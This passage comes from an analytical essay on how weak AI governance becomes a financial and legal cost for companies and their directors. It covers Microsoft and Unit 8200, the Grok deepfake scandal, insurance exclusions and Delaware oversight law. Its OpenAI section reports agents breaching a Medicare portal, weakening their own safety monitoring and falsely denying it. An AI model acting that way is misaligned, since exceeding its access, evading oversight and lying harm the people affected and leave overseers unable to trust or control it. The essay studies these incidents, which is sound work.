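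The cut-off may also have saved Microsoft money. The recordings were on servers in the European Union, which exposed the company to possible lawsuits and regulatory fines, according to Ynetnews. EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $11 billion for Microsoft. A fine close to that is very unlikely, but even 1% of the maximum would be more than a year's revenue from the unit. A shareholder who cares only about money could therefore support the decision.

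A sceptical investor could still ask whether disabling the services helped the people under surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian's account of this. Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the report, when it could still refuse to take part in the surveillance but probably could no longer interrupt it.

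The published accounts barely mention directors. Neither Smith's message nor Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions the board, and Nolan attributes Google's decisions to its managers. Shareholders cannot tell from these documents whether directors at either company approved the decisions or only heard about them.

### A limit before the sale and a limit enforced after it

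Google needed very little information to decide to leave the drone-swarm contest, because the product's description made its purpose obvious. No customer depended on the product yet, and Google had no revenue to lose. A company can easily apply or drop this kind of limit, and Google deleted its weapons pledge in 2025 without needing anyone's permission.

Such a limit works only for products with an obvious purpose, which cloud storage and general-purpose AI models don't have. Unit 8200 could buy the same storage as any business, and a review before the sale would have depended largely on what the unit chose to tell Microsoft.

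Enforcing a limit after the sale can be much more precise. Microsoft cut off the services involved in the surveillance and kept the rest of the contract. But it needed evidence it could not collect itself, gave up revenue it was already earning, and alarmed a customer that had built its systems around Azure. Other governments will have noticed and may ask for contracts that make a cut-off impossible. Globes reported that people in the industry believe Amazon's and Google's Nimbus agreements in Israel already make it hard for the companies to cancel on their own initiative.

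A vendor therefore has to secure its right to enforce a limit while negotiating the sale. It can ask for the right to suspend a single service and for the customer to agree to answer questions about credible allegations. Microsoft's standard terms allowed it to disable specific services in Israel, where it also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of them had complied with the terms.

Microsoft's position with the Pentagon is less clear. Smith wrote that the company has applied its ban on mass surveillance "in every country around the world", but in May 2026 it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". If the Pentagon used Microsoft's cloud to analyse purchased location data on millions of people, that might be lawful and still break the rule Microsoft enforced against Unit 8200.

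## When weak AI governance becomes a cost: Grok, rogue agents, lawsuits and insurance

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, could give the Grok chatbot a photograph of a real person and tell it to undress them. xAI could have found this problem by using its own app, whereas Microsoft learned from a newspaper that a customer had broken its rules.

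Campaigners for stricter AI governance often argue that failures like this cause material losses for shareholders. Grok is a good test of that argument because the harm was serious and public, and xAI's new parent company, SpaceX, soon had to publish accounts.

### The safeguards xAI lacked

Grok produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including tens of thousands that appeared to show children, according to DW. Around that time, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. His statement covered only naked images, whereas Reuters described many of the images as showing women, and sometimes minors, in underwear or revealing bikinis. Such an image of a child can be illegal even if the child is not naked.

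Grok's safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms, reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). It is hard to see how so few people could have tested an image editor before it reached that many users.

The weak filters were partly deliberate. xAI sold Grok as less restricted than its rivals, with "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes that filter less. In March, even after the scandal, Musk said Grok's image generator allowed anything allowed in an R-rated film, as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's Spicy mode as a risk*.

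The clearest governance failure was in X's risk reports. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that the chatbot is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. X might argue that Grok is a separate service.

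X first warned users that it would punish anyone who asked Grok for illegal content. In January xAI also said it had begun blocking requests for sexualised images of real people. Reuters later found that Grok would still make such images, even when the user said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

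### Investigations without a large fine

Governments reacted quickly, but most of their investigations are still open or were when last reported:

| Where | What happened | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January | Still open in early December |
| Britain | The media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January | Since October, Ofcom has been deciding whether X met its legal duties |
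| Indonesia and Malaysia | Both temporarily blocked Grok in January | Both later restored access |
| France | Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning | Musk ignored the summons in April |
| Canada, Brazil and California | Authorities opened investigations | Open in April |
| High Court, London | Jess Asato, a member of parliament, asked for an order forcing xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok | Asato was seeking the order in July |
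| United States | People sued xAI in several class actions, in which a few claimants sue for a larger group | Open in May |

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and the design of the site, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. The Commission had not yet opened its Grok investigation, so the fine was not a cost of that scandal.

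A future fine could be much larger. Ofcom can charge up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The EU's limit is 6%. The amounts depend on whose revenue the regulator counts:

| Revenue counted | 2025 revenue | Ofcom maximum | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI division, which includes X | $3.2 billion | $320 million | $192 million |
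| All of SpaceX | $18.67 billion | $1.87 billion | $1.12 billion |

Even the two larger maximum fines total only about $3 billion. SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), so it could pay both with about 6% of that. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and Vergnolle notes that the US administration is pressing Europe to enforce the law less strictly.

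Losing access to a country could cost a company more than a fine. SpaceX warned prospective shareholders that misuse of its AI products might lead to such a loss, "which has occurred in the past". Its satellite internet business, Starlink, is also exposed. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets over alleged violations by X, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus. SpaceX did not own X then, but it now owns both X and Grok, which gives a court or government more reason to treat the businesses as one.

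### What happened to xAI's money

xAI announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, while the images were spreading. Investors had probably agreed to most of that before the scandal, so the round is weak evidence that they didn't care. SpaceX bought xAI in February in a deal that valued the combined company at more than $1 trillion, but Musk controlled both companies, so that price is weak evidence too.

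The stock-market listing in June is better evidence, because outsiders had to decide whether to buy. SpaceX raised $75 billion. Bloomberg Government reported that SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, had complained that SpaceX left out important facts about xAI, including the departure of most of its co-founders. SOC owned no SpaceX shares, and the listing went ahead. But buyers were also paying for a rocket and satellite company, and many might have accepted a troubled chatbot as part of the deal.

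Advertising revenue gives the best hint of a loss. It fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, when the scandal peaked, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX blamed an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. The timing fits either explanation, because advertisers on X generally have no long-term commitments and could have left at once over the scandal or over problems with the tools. A list of the advertisers who left, with their reasons, would be much better evidence.

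Subscription revenue from Grok and X, by contrast, rose by $177 million in the same quarter. Some subscribers may have paid for the features that regulators objected to. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

Some business customers did not stay away either. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That $15 billion a year is nearly five times what SpaceX's whole AI division earned in 2025. Anthropic needed the capacity and was evidently willing to buy it from SpaceX despite Grok's safety record.

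SpaceX has set money aside for lawsuits, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of it is for Grok. The lawsuits also concern privacy and patents (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). In December 2025, SpaceX had reserved $530 million for possible litigation losses. In August 2026, it reported $354 million for losses it considered probable, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*. The figure might be lower because SpaceX had settled some cases or was counting differently.

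Even if all of the $354 million were for Grok, it would equal about 2% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. ABC7 New York's *SpaceX posts loss in first report as a public company* (2026) reports that SpaceX's second-quarter revenue rose more than 90% from a year earlier, to $7.8 billion. The company lost $541 million in the quarter, less than half what analysts had expected.

#### The Pentagon's decision

The Pentagon adopted Grok during the scandal. On 12 January, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the department's AI platform, the same week Ofcom began its investigation. xAI also reached its February deal for classified systems while investigations were open in several countries. Grok did not go live on the platform until the end of August, but neither did ChatGPT, so the scandal probably did not cause the delay.

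The Pentagon can reasonably say that a consumer app's image editor is a poor guide to how well a model summarises intelligence reports. It also had a strong interest in adding suppliers. But a company with two or three people working on safety has probably missed problems in other parts of its model, and a buyer of military software would normally want to know about that.

In the first months of 2026, this kind of safety record had little effect on the government's choice of AI vendor, and accepting the Pentagon's contract terms mattered far more. Federal agencies provided about one-fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, or $3.7 billion, so losing their goodwill would have been very expensive, but there is no sign that Grok's images put it at risk.

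A different company might have suffered more. SpaceX is large and supplies rockets that the government needs. Musk also holds 85.1% of the votes, so other shareholders cannot remove him. A startup whose only product was an image editor would have had no satellite revenue to pay its lawyers. An app-store ban, which some US lawmakers demanded for Grok and X, could have put it out of business.

### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare breach

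The harm at OpenAI began with the model's own actions. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites or running code. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

In June one of these agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", as the Australian magazine Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

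If the direct effects were minor, compensation and repairs should not cost OpenAI much. The three-month delay may be more expensive. A government that learns of a breach months late has lost time to check its own systems, has to explain to the public why it did not know, and has an obvious reason to write stricter rules. OpenAI would share the cost of new Australian rules with its competitors, so even a large cost might not be recorded as a loss from this incident.

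On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Directors' duty of oversight requires a working reporting system, and these agents interfered with part of one.

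The count of 19 can mislead, because a company that investigates its agents thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't investigate. If investors penalize companies for a high count, they give every lab a reason to publish less. The delay in telling Australia is much better evidence of weak governance, since OpenAI could have told it sooner regardless of what the agent did.

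A usage policy would have been little help here, because it sets rules for customers. The liability limits in a vendor's contracts also don't protect the vendor from claims by outsiders. Patrick Meson, a corporate lawyer writing on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, cites a market analysis that found 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at the customer's monthly fee. An Australian health agency that never bought the product and a woman whose photograph a stranger gave to Grok have not agreed to such a cap.

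### Lawsuits over AI claims and lawsuits over AI harm

Counts of "AI lawsuits" often combine two kinds of case. In one, investors say that a company exaggerated its AI and that they overpaid for its shares. In the other, people say that an AI system injured them, discriminated against them or used their property.

| | Exaggerated claims | Harm done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | Shareholders or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets | People harmed, consumer regulators, state attorneys general |
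| What they must show | The company misled investors about something material | The company broke a law or a duty to the person harmed |
| How they measure the loss | How far the false statement raised the share price | The injury, or a penalty set by law |
| Would better safeguards help? | Usually not, because accurate statements would have been enough | Often |
| Examples | Presto Automation, Delphia | Grok, Workday, Rite Aid |

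Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, told investors that its AI took orders at drive-through windows. The SEC found that another company's technology had taken the orders at first, and that Presto's later version needed human help with the great majority of them. Presto settled in January 2025 without paying a penalty. In March 2024 the SEC had fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. The fines were small, and none of the three cases involved an AI system that hurt anybody.

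Most of the growth in AI securities class actions also comes from this first group. Cornerstone Research, which tracks the suits with Stanford Law School, counted 7 AI-related filings in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. The 2024 filings made up roughly 7% of that year's securities class actions, which totaled about 225. Companies also talked about AI far more in those years, which gave lawyers more statements to challenge, so the rise in filings is weak evidence that AI systems were doing more damage.

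Courts dismiss a large share of securities class actions, and nearly all of the rest settle. The median settlement across all subjects was $14 million in 2024. That is negligible for a company the size of Alphabet but could be a year's profit for a small listed software firm.

A scandal like Grok's can produce both types of suit, so an analyst who adds the two together may count the same failure twice.

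Meson describes several cases of harm. The Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial-recognition software that the company had not properly tested or monitored. Massachusetts settled with a student lender whose AI models produced worse results for applicants of some races and immigration statuses. A federal court let job applicants proceed with a case against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that the vendor itself may be liable for age discrimination. The Workday case could matter a great deal to AI vendors, because people usually assume that the employer pays.

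The first two cases involved modest sums. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition, and the Massachusetts lender paid $2.5 million. These two cases alone might not convince a sceptical investor that AI failures are more than a minor legal expense.

Anthropic's copyright settlement is the best counterexample. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had found that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the cost came from how Anthropic got the copies. A legal review before the downloads could have prevented most of it. The settlement equalled almost 60% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of that year, which is material by any ordinary standard.

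The settlement was so much larger than the others mainly because copyright law sets damages for each work, and Anthropic had copied hundreds of thousands of works. A privacy or child-protection law that set damages for each image could make three million images very expensive. The size of a loss therefore depends much more on which law the company broke than on how much harm it did.

### What share prices can show

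Researchers often use an event study to measure what a piece of bad news costs shareholders. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that expected movement from what happened around the announcement:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and it falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%. Its expected return is −1.2%, so its abnormal return is −1.8%. The researchers average abnormal returns over many companies, because one company's share price moves for many reasons.

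Security breaches, an older type of technology failure, give some idea of how much market value a company is likely to lose after an AI incident. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, studied 66 breaches between 1996 and 2001. The companies lost an average of 2.1% of their value within two days. That is a substantial loss, but many of those companies depended on their websites for nearly all their sales, and investors were not used to breaches, so it would be unwise to apply the 2.1% to AI incidents today.

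The best-known share price fall after an AI mistake is Alphabet's. In February 2023 an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error about a space telescope, and the shares fell nearly 8% in a day, wiping out about $100 billion in market value. But Microsoft had announced a rival AI search engine the day before. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind, and the error gave them a reason to think so. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of what one wrong answer costs.

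A single incident can rarely show whether such events affect a company's share price, because ordinary daily moves can hide the effect, as with Microsoft's cut-off of Unit 8200. If abnormal returns typically vary by 2% a day, averaging over 100 unrelated incidents reduces the uncertainty to about 0.2%, and a researcher could detect an average loss of roughly 0.4%. For a company worth $3 trillion, a 0.4% loss is $12 billion, so an effect too small to detect in one incident could still be large in dollars.

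Such a study cannot include either of this section's main cases. xAI was private when the images appeared, and SpaceX did not list until June. OpenAI was private when its agent entered the Medicare portal. A sample of listed companies leaves out many of the companies most likely to cause an AI incident, because their shares have not been publicly traded.

### What insurers will no longer cover

It is becoming less safe for boards to assume, as many probably do, that their companies' existing insurance covers lawsuits over AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. This insurance covers claims such as bodily injury, property damage and defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for other policies, including those that cover lawsuits against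 directors and officers. This exclusion removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

Insurers worry more about thousands of connected claims than about one large claim. A house fire in Leeds does not make a fire in Bristol more likely, so an insurer that covers houses in many cities can expect to pay for only a few fires at a time. If 5,000 companies use the same AI model and it develops a fault, they may all claim in the same month. Insurers also have only a few years of data on AI losses to use when setting premiums.

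Exclusions are optional, and an insurer can still offer cover at a higher price. Meson reports that cyber insurers have added questions about AI to their renewal forms, and that companies with poor answers may pay more or get less cover. Higher premiums could become one of the more useful measures of what weak governance costs, since companies pay them whether or not anything goes wrong.

An invented example shows the effect of an exclusion. A company settles an AI lawsuit for $100 million and spends $10 million on its defence. Its policy pays up to $50 million after the company has paid the first $5 million.

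| | With cover | With an AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement and legal costs | $110 million | $110 million |
| Insurer pays | $50 million | $0 |
| Company pays | $60 million | $110 million |

The exclusion also affects the accounts before anyone pays. Under US accounting rules, a company records a liability once a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. If its insurer will probably pay part, the company can usually record that payment as an asset, which offsets part of the loss. An exclusion removes that asset, so the whole loss reduces shareholders' equity. A lender that looks at the company's debts relative to its equity may then charge more, or demand early repayment if the loan agreement allows it.

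SpaceX has $51 billion in cash, so it can act as its own insurer. It told investors that it uses its own funds to cover losses from cyberattacks and data breaches, and that it does not usually insure its satellites. In this example, a company with $80 million in cash could survive with insurance but would go bankrupt without it. Even the largest AI developers have some concerns about coverage, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus about how much insurance it can get.

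An exclusion can also leave the injured person without compensation. If the vendor has capped its liability at a month's fee, a business that uses its model bears nearly all of the loss from a faulty decision. If the business's insurer also excludes AI, the business must pay from its own funds, and a small one may not have enough. Large customers can respond by asking vendors for higher caps and proof of insurance before they sign. A vendor with weak safeguards may then lose the sale, and no one will report the lost revenue as an AI incident.

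## What directors must oversee: the Boeing case and its application to AI

Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors to try in good faith to set up a reporting system for the company's central risks, and to act on its warnings. The closest precedent for AI safety is the Boeing case. After two 737 MAX planes crashed because of faulty software, shareholders sued the directors for having no system that would have alerted the board to the problem.

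### How the duty developed

Lawyers call such suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. Judge Morgan Zurn (2021) reviewed the history of these claims in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* before ruling on the 737 MAX suit. In *Caremark*, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try to ensure that a reasonable reporting system exists. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable, and he called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

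The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach it. Directors may utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or they may set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job, which the courts call bad faith. A director who reads a safety report and badly misjudges it has probably not acted in bad faith, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. But it may well be bad faith for a director to know that the board gets no safety reports and do nothing about it.

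*Stone* also made oversight part of the duty of loyalty. According to Meson, this means charter clauses that excuse directors from paying for carelessness cannot protect a director who loses an oversight suit.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned food safety, whereas many of the earlier cases concerned accounting fraud and other financial wrongdoing. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had complied with at least some food-safety rules, but its board had no food-safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject, and no process that required managers to report on it. Managers received warnings that the directors apparently never saw. The Delaware Supreme Court treated food safety as "mission critical" and held that a board could not simply leave it to management's discretion. Shareholders could sue even without evidence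 that the directors had ignored a specific warning.

### What Boeing's board did not have

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the model it was based on, and they tended to push the nose up in flight. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that was prone to false readings, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the system. MCAS forced down one plane in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people.

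Boeing asked the court to dismiss the shareholders' suit before any trial, so Zurn had to assume that their detailed allegations were true. According to those allegations, none of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finance and production, and it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX. The chief executive's monthly reports covered sales and deliveries. Employees could take safety complaints to an internal review body, but it had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, a manager at the 737 factory wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off", but no such complaint reached the directors.

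The board was slow to react even after the first crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to write to the directors about it, and their first call on the subject was optional. At the December meeting they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that included the crash. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation, and the second plane crashed two weeks later. The board did not discuss the aircraft's safety at length until April, after the American regulator had grounded it.

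Shareholders in such a suit act on behalf of the company, which receives any money the directors pay. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholders had to show that a majority of directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability and could not decide impartially. Zurn called this "extremely difficult" but ruled that they had done it on both grounds. The board had no reporting system for aircraft safety, and it had treated the first crash as a public-relations problem when it should have investigated.

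To show bad faith, the shareholders also needed evidence that the directors knew they were failing in their duties. Zurn found evidence of this in what the directors said. Days after the second crash, one director proposed giving a whole meeting to quality, and recalled that another company's board had started every meeting with product safety. The lead director, David Calhoun, later falsely told newspapers that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash.

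Delaware lets shareholders demand certain corporate records before they sue, and Boeing had handed over more than 44,100 documents. Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that if these contained no evidence in the directors' favour, none existed. If a board discusses safety but keeps no record of it, a court could therefore infer that the discussion never happened.

The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) summarises the other terms: at least three directors must have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, different people must serve as chief executive and chair, and the board must keep the independent aerospace safety committee it created in 2019. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) describes the settlement as one of the largest ever in a suit of this type. But Boeing had estimated the cost of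 the crashes and the grounding at more than $22 billion, so it recovered only about 1% of its loss.

### The second Boeing suit

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Several people suffered minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. The difference in the board's conduct explains most of the difference in outcome:

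| | Before the 2018 and 2019 crashes | Before the 2024 blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for aircraft safety | None | Independent directors with relevant expertise |
| Safety at board meetings | Often not mentioned | Discussed at every meeting |
| Employees' safety complaints | No route to the board | Regular updates on a confidential reporting programme |
| Response to the accident | Optional call after 25 days | Safety committee met within a day |
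| Ruling | Suit may proceed | Suit dismissed |

The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports to the board and argued that nearly all of them were ignored warnings. Zurn replied that treating the reports this way would turn good reporting into "evidence of disloyalty". A warning counts against directors only if it reached them, clearly called for action, and pointed to the kind of failure that later occurred. Reports about inexperienced workers mostly concerned business risk, and reports about debris left in planes were unrelated to missing bolts.

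After the second Boeing ruling, a long list of model incidents is more likely to protect an AI company's directors than to help the people who sue them, provided the directors respond to the incidents. This should encourage boards to ask for bad news.

But the ruling also shows how little the duty protects the public, because directors can meet it by trying, even if the product stays dangerous. For two years, Boeing's directors had read that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. The 2023 report said the company's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn still found no bad faith, because managers were working on the problem and telling the board about it.

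### The suits that reached trial

Meta's directors were among the first to face a trial on an oversight claim. Investors accused them of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations at Facebook, including those involving the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. They also said the board had agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to shield chief executive Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. The investors originally sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

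The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to take the stand. In April 2026 the court approved a payment of $190 million, less than 3% of the amount sought. The money came from the directors' insurance, and Meta agreed to strengthen its privacy oversight and whistleblower protections, as reported in Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. The settlement left it unclear what a judge would have required of the directors.

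The Blue Bell case went as far as a trial, which ended in early 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak. A Bloomberg Law analyst thought the directors would very probably win, although their testimony had raised doubts about whether the company had a proper system for reporting warnings (*Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial*, 2026).

### Legal risk and business risk

Courts have enforced the duty mainly where a board neglected safety or legal requirements. They have been much more reluctant to enforce it when a company took a business risk and lost money. In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders blamed the bank's directors for its losses on subprime mortgages. The judge wrote that a court can almost never tell in hindsight whether directors evaluated a business risk correctly.

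The SolarWinds ruling of 2022 is more relevant to AI. Hackers had used the company's software to get into its customers' networks, and shareholders said the board had neglected cybersecurity. The court held that directors decide how much effort to put into stopping outside criminals, unless a law requires particular precautions. It added that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though it could imagine liability in an extreme case.

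AI companies face both kinds of risk, and some of the most serious dangers are hard to classify:

| Event | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model makes sexual images of children | Legal risk | Such images can be illegal |
| The company's own agent breaks into a government website | Probably legal risk | Laws restrict access to computers, though they may require intent |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | Business risk, unless a law requires safeguards | Similar to SolarWinds |
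| A customer leaves because of a usage limit | Business risk | No law requires the company to make the sale |

The third row could change quickly. If a state requires AI developers to test for dangerous capabilities or report incidents, a board that ignores the requirement neglects a legal obligation, even if an outsider causes the harm. New AI safety laws therefore increase directors' legal exposure without any change in Delaware law.

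The law is less clear when a danger is grave but unregulated. Zurn's 2021 ruling relied on aircraft safety being central to Boeing's business, but she also noted that an outside regulator supervised aircraft safety. Shareholders of an AI company would stress that safety is central to its product, and the directors would answer that no regulator approves a model the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a plane. If people died, the shareholders would have the better argument, but they could not be confident of winning.

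Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by 14 May 2026. None appears to have done so since. Bongiorno and colleagues also point out that companies often cannot tell why a model behaves as it does, which makes internal monitoring harder. Directors need to know what the company's tests can miss, even if they do not understand the mathematics of a language model. One good reason to ask is that some of OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring.

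### A board that receives no incident reports

Suppose a company sells AI agents to hospitals and banks. Its safety team records 40 incidents in a year, including several in which agents entered systems without permission. The chief executive sees the list, but the board does not. The board has no committee for model safety, and its meetings cover revenue, hiring and computing. Then an agent copies thousands of patient records and publishes them. The company pays $300 million in fines and settlements, and shareholders demand the board's records.

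These directors face a serious risk of liability. Their only product is AI agents, so they would struggle to deny that the agents' safety is central to the business. Privacy law also makes the agents' safety a legal risk. The records contain no reports, and managers had warnings that never reached the board, as at Blue Bell and Boeing. If the directors argued that their audit committee oversaw risk in general, they would be repeating an argument that Zurn rejected when Boeing's directors made it in 2021.

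A court would still need to find bad faith. It might infer bad faith from the complete absence of any system, and could do so much more easily if a director had sent an email asking why the board never sees incidents. The suit would probably survive a motion to dismiss, which would give the directors a strong reason to settle.

The directors would probably avoid liability if a few facts were different. If the board had asked for quarterly incident reports, discussed them and followed up, and the safety team had hidden the worst case, the directors would have tried in good faith to oversee the risk, even though the company would still lose $300 million.

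### A board that gives up a contract

Another company has a $200 million government contract. The government demands access for all lawful purposes, but the company wants to keep a usage limit on autonomous weapons. The directors read estimates of the cost, question the general counsel and the head of sales, and discuss the chance that the government will designate the company a supply-chain risk. They vote to keep the limit. The government cancels the contract and makes the designation, and the company's value falls by $2 billion.

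The loss is more than six times that of the company with the agents, yet these directors are probably safe from liability. They knew about the risk and made a decision, so the business judgment rule protects them. No law required them to sell on the government's terms. If the company is a public benefit corporation, the directors can also cite its stated purpose as a reason for their decision.

Zurn's 2021 opinion applied the same distinction to Boeing's directors, who might have been liable for not looking into safety but were free to make an unpopular decision about pay. When Muilenburg left Boeing, they let him keep unvested shares worth about $38.6 million. Shareholders challenged this too, but Zurn dismissed the claim because the directors could reasonably have wanted to avoid a public fight that would harm the company further.

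The directors could lose that protection if one of them owned part of a rival bidding for the contract, or if they had refused without reading anything. They would also have to monitor what followed, including any legal duties that a designation created.

A board that accepts the contract has the same protection, unless it knows that the customer will use the model illegally and that the company will break the law by helping. In a 2011 case about the mining company Massey Energy, the court found it conceivable that its leaders had knowingly pursued profit by flouting mine safety laws.

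### How likely personal liability is

Law firms have given boards fairly strong warnings about AI. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) suggests that even well-governed companies may lack the minimum reporting system because they have adopted AI so quickly. Meson argues that directors' personal exposure begins before the company switches on an AI tool. *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era* (Sneider, 2026) cites "successful claims" against the boards of Boeing and Blue Bell.

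Both claims survived a motion to dismiss, and the Boeing claim then settled, but neither outcome is a judgment against a director, so calling the claims "successful" is misleading. As of July 2025, no shareholder had ever won on the theory that a board utterly failed to exercise oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025). Law firms also sell the advice they say boards need, so they have an interest in making the danger sound imminent.

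The warnings do have some basis, because more claims have got past the first stage since *Marchand*. Recent examples include a suit over sexual misconduct at eXp World Holdings, which Akin describes, and one discussed in Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). A 2023 ruling about McDonald's also extended the oversight duty to officers within their own areas of responsibility, so at an AI company it could apply to the head of safety.

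A director in a serious case is therefore more likely to face years of litigation, embarrassing emails quoted in a published court opinion, and a settlement than a judgment. Insurers have often paid these settlements, but Blue Bell's directors went to trial without such cover, as the title of Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) indicates. A board whose policy contains W. R. Berkley's broad AI exclusion could also lack cover, so directors should read their policy before taking comfort from the low success rate of these suits.

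### What a defensible process contains

After the second Boeing ruling, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advised boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, make sure that problems reach the right people and get fixed, and keep a record made at the time. For an AI developer, that would mean roughly the following:

- A named committee has model safety in its charter and puts it on the agenda of every meeting. At least some members should know enough to question the safety team.
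- Managers report serious incidents to the committee quickly, and others on a fixed schedule. Boeing's rule is to report significant safety events within 24 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable. Employees also need a way to reach the committee without going through the chief executive.
- The minutes show what directors asked, what they decided and who had to follow up. A slide that calls safety a core value is of little use, since Boeing's directors had those before the crashes.
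- Before the company refuses or accepts a major contract, directors see estimates for both choices, including the bad outcomes.

The last item is the one most specific to usage limits. The invented example below shows the profit a company might lose over the life of a contract, compared with keeping it and having no trouble:

| | Refuse the contract | Accept the contract |
|---|---|---|
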